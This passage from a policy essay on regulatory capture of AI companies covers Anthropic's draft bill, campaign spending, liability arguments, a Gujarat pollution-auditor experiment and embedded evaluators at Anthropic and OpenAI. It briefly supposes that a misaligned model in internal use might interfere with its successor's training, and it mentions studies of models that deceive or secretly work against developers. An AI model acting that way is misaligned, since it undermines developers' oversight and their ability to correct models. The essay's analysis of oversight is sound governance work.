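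Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety because the harm from a factory accident is limited, and the harm from losing control of an AI system might not be. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. The government in effect did this once, to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, in what he calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

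That incident suggests that Anthropic's motive was to protect itself rather than to weaken safety rules in general. In another post, which Hashim quotes, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. Hashim similarly describes a company protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

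Fear of arbitrary enforcement is a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile secretary could keep a model off the market for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A delay that long matters because the leading developers are often only a few months apart. But this fear explains only part of the draft. A company worried about political enforcement has no obvious reason to let evaluators certify themselves, and banning states from ordering suspensions would not restrain a hostile president.

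Congress could protect companies from abuse without making emergencies so hard to deal with. For example, it could let the secretary suspend a model at once but require a judge to approve any suspension longer than a week. The judge could decide without deferring to the secretary, as Anthropic wanted, while the model stayed off the market. A false alarm would then keep a model off the market for days instead of weeks.

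Whether the draft counts as capture depends on what happens next. Congress had not granted the request, and public criticism led Anthropic to promise changes. Outsiders could object in time only because the draft leaked. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, argues that AI companies should not write such laws at all. But companies in most industries suggest legislative text, and lawmakers can learn from it. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by publishing every draft a company sends them, so that critics don't have to rely on leaks.

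### Campaign money

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group started in August 2025, had more than $100 million in early commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposed state rules it saw as restrictive and favoured a single national approach. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

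Meta set up its own groups, including one for California state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Campaign spending shows more clearly than the companies' policy papers that the industry is divided. If all the large developers wanted costly rules to keep out newcomers, they would not be paying for opposing campaigns. Leading the Future's attack on Bores also fits the theory of corrosive capture well, because it warns other legislators that they may face similar attacks if they sponsor a similar bill. As with threats against regulators, the warning can deter them even if Bores wins. When a legislator decides not to introduce a bill, there is no vote or amendment for researchers to find.

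Anthropic's donation suggests that it wanted some regulation, but doesn't show how strict it wanted the rules to be. Eight months later, its draft bill was weaker than the one already before Congress. A company can sincerely prefer candidates who support AI safety and still lobby them to soften the rules that would affect it most.

### Whether the industry wants to escape existing law

The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout thinks the differences between the companies matter less than what their requests have in common. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that preemption, a special AI regulator and the antitrust waiver would all free AI companies from laws that apply to everyone else. Asking for new regulation could then be a way to weaken oversight, if the new rules replace stronger existing ones.

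She gives three reasons why companies might want this. The technology industry developed under Section 230, a US law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, so its investors are used to special treatment. People who are good at forecasting AI risks may know little about how the law already deals with dangerous products. And immunity could be worth trillions of dollars, and a new regulator is easier to control than an old one.

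Teachout would rely more on lawsuits. If people harmed by a product can sue its maker, investors have a reason not to fund dangerous products. She credits liability with making cars safer and forcing drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also wants many different enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens, because an industry that captures one federal agency would still face the other enforcers.

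This is a strong argument against broad preemption. It applies to the mortgage rulings described earlier and to any AI bill that leaves a single federal department in charge. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses her concern by letting state attorneys general enforce its rules, though they could not enforce stricter state rules.

Her argument fits the companies' proposals on lawsuits less well. OpenAI's proposal opposes giving companies "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Cimino says Anthropic's draft preserves state common law on liability. The FRONTIER Act leaves generally applicable state laws in place, although it gives licensed evaluators broad immunity. Judging by these texts, the companies ask to escape state safety rules and some antitrust law, but not lawsuits from people their models injure.

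Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of lawsuits would not make it careful enough. Proving what caused the harm might take years, and a court cannot compensate people who have died. Lawsuits can add to rules that prevent catastrophes but cannot replace them. This is close to Teachout's own position that new safety laws should build on existing ones.

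The requests that would weaken oversight most are therefore easy to miss in a bill that also creates new duties. A company can support audits, disclosure and even emergency powers while asking Congress to override state laws and deny officials the power to update the rules. The duties in such a bill might all be stricter than current law when it passes but too weak a few years later, when no state or agency could change them. In September 2026, the most viable proposal in Congress appeared to be a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). In the long run, its preemption clause and the power it gives officials to raise standards will matter more than the number of duties it creates.

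## Who chooses, pays and can overrule outside evaluators

Mandatory audits do little good if the auditors have reason to please the company. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where many factories had to submit yearly pollution audits and normally chose and paid their own auditors.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants over two years for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of the plants to stay under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had independent teams re-measure a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to their accuracy.

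Teams also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system. Its auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true share was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered around 140 milligrams per cubic metre, just under the limit of 150, and very few were near 160. Honest readings from hundreds of different plants would not show this pattern, which suggests that auditors made up numbers that were legal but still believable.

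Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that would take a plant from the middle of the range to cleaner than roughly 58% of the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

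The same auditor might behave differently depending on who assigns the work and whether anyone rechecks it. Suppose an auditor expects $5,000 in future fees from a plant and has a 60% chance of losing them by reporting a violation. Honesty costs the auditor $3,000 on average. If a false report has a 1% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $50,000, lying costs only $500 on average. If auditors are assigned at random, the plant can't drop the auditor, so honesty costs nothing. Rechecking one report in five raises the average cost of lying to $10,000.

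With these numbers, either change alone would be enough to make an auditor honest. Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered most. Knowing this would help anyone who wants to copy the reform, because some parts of it are much harder to apply to AI than others.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues note that corporate auditors and credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. With AI, the conflict often comes from evaluators' need for access rather than money. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to charge for model use. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can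 apparently operate without the companies' money. But it can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A company that dislikes a report could invite a different evaluator next time, much as a Gujarati factory could hire a different auditor.

A law that gave evaluators a right of access and let a public body assign them could solve that problem, but a central fund would not.

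Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators, and few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. But even a small pool would help. If four organisations were qualified and a public body drew one at random each year, an evaluator would have only a 25% chance of returning to the same company the next year, which would give it much less reason to please that company. However, a new team would have to spend weeks learning how each company works.

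Rechecking an evaluator's findings is harder for AI than for chimneys. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI evaluator may have to combine test scores, staff interviews and internal records into a judgement that honest experts can disagree about. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A regulator could catch false results by rerunning a random sample of a company's tests, but it would miss a danger that the company had never tested for.

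The factories also had a regulator that could punish them. If no authority can act on an evaluator's findings, more truthful reports may not make AI companies behave better, except by embarrassing them.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions, and says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

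Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look “Under the Hood”* (Syzov, 2026) quotes the main terms. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

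METR's first report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redactions can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

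METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. For this report, it had the right to redact anything non-public, not just the narrower categories it announced in October. If it keeps to those categories, later reports should contain more evidence.

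METR has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's original February risk report would probably not have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted that conclusion only because of later evidence, including results from its own tests. In November, as described earlier, METR said Anthropic might have crossed an early-warning threshold sooner than the company thought.

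METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

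The number matters because Anthropic's framework has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the estimate falls just under it. That is uncomfortably similar to the Gujarat audits, but the bunching there was convincing because it appeared across hundreds of plants, and a single honest estimate can easily fall just short of two. Anthropic also gave METR the less flattering version, which a company trying to hide something would not have done.

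*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic.

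METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't simply defer to the company, but outsiders can't see which problems it let pass. Working in Anthropic's offices could make it more deferential. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, but Kwak's story of the regulator who told a bank executive "I'm one of you" was about that kind of relationship. Examiners also draw power from the fact that a bank can't send them home, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could presumably withdraw the invitation.

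### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by September 22 OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

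Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each member of the team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

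Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The terms also bar Transluce from publishing any results about models OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a misaligned model in internal use might interfere with its successor's training, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out.

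The full findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The people who settle a dispute over a damaging finding might therefore also be responsible for the company's commercial success.

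| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR, with free tokens and equipment from Anthropic | Transluce, with computing and equipment from OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | The state's audit rules | The state's audit rules | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices, using access that Anthropic grants | The two agree on a subject, and OpenAI decides on access |
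| Who controls publication | The auditor reports to the regulator | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR, after redactions in set categories | Transluce, after redactions and only about released models |
| Who can end it | The plant, by hiring someone else | Not the plant | Anthropic, presumably | It expires after six weeks, and OpenAI can refuse further access |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has more time and people. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for publishing findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms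 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the records don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also keeps Apollo from reporting what employees know but nobody wrote down.

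OpenAI employees may hesitate to talk to outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

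The other two agreements differ. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public would be unwise to rely on it as an auditor.

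### Other ways to protect oversight

Outside evaluators can inform a regulator but can't stop an industry from influencing it. Moss and Carpenter review measures that might stop this influence, and agencies already use several of them.

Dividing power among several regulators makes it harder for an industry to win them all over. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that when each regulator has only part of the information, each has less room to do an industry favours, and secret deals become more expensive. If a company needed to win over two agencies and had an independent 30% chance with each, its chance of winning over both would be 9%.

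The argument that two regulators are safer than one is mostly theoretical, and McCarty's work suggests that it may fail in complex fields. Splitting 20 specialists between two agencies leaves each with ten, and both may rely on the industry for explanations, in which case their mistakes would no longer be independent. Companies may also be able to choose their regulator, as American banks did when they picked the more lenient of several supervisors, so a second regulator adds safety only if the company has to satisfy both.

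Kwak proposes appointing official "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. This would cost little and could help against cultural capture, but Moss and Carpenter report no trial of it. The Boeing case gives some reason to doubt that more internal dissent would be enough, because FAA managers approved the company's rudder-cable proposal even though at least 18 agency officials had advised against it. A devil's advocate would probably need the right to a written answer that outsiders could read. Otherwise, the job could become a formality that makes weak decisions look carefully considered.

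A public-interest group with a formal role can say in public what an official might keep quiet. Daniel Schwarcz studied programmes that represent consumers in regulation and found that, to work, they need representatives with a shared purpose and focus, and organisations with both legitimacy and expertise. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull's case studies also suggest that consumers organise more successfully than Stigler's theory predicts. AI expertise is expensive, and the groups that have it need donors. Some donors to AI safety groups have also invested in Anthropic, so a group with a formal role should have to disclose its funding.

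Journalists can make up for some of the public's weakness. Dyck, Moss and Zingales found that members of Congress in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns on an issue after an exposé about it. But press coverage tends to come after harm. Congress overrode the chemical industry's objections and passed the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste after the contamination at Love Canal in New York had become a national scandal. Coverage that came after the harm would be too late if the harm were an irreversible catastrophe.

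Whistleblowers can report a danger before it becomes a disaster. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, Dyck, Adair Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 17% of them and auditors 10%. But most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. The study covers financial fraud, where an employee may recognise a false account quite easily, while an AI researcher may only suspect that a test was inadequate. Legal protection can also invite complaints from people with personal grudges, so someone has to tell good reports from bad ones.

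Courts can overturn a captured agency's decision, and judges with lifetime appointments are harder to pressure than officials. But somebody with legal standing has to sue, and as Engstrom warned, the worst favours may be decisions not to act. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz therefore suggest that the White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of US regulations should also review agencies' inaction. They think this office is hard to capture because it oversees rules for every industry. But the office is part of the president's administration, so it would be a poor safeguard when the industry's influence comes through the White House.

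In-house expertise makes an agency less dependent on what companies tell it. Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers and found that the health agencies, which had built up their own scientific and technical competence, were more independent of the industries they regulate. This suggests that expertise helps, but the agencies also differ in other ways, including who their political opponents are. McCarty recommends giving officials training and career paths that don't depend on the regulated industry.

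For AI this would be expensive, because the government would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world for the same people, and those it trained might leave for the industry. The government could begin with a small team that rechecks random samples of evaluators' work, but its members would need to be skilled enough to disagree with both the company and the evaluator. Without such a team, the government could still assign evaluators at random and pay them from a central fund, but it would have no good way to decide who was right when two evaluators disagreed.
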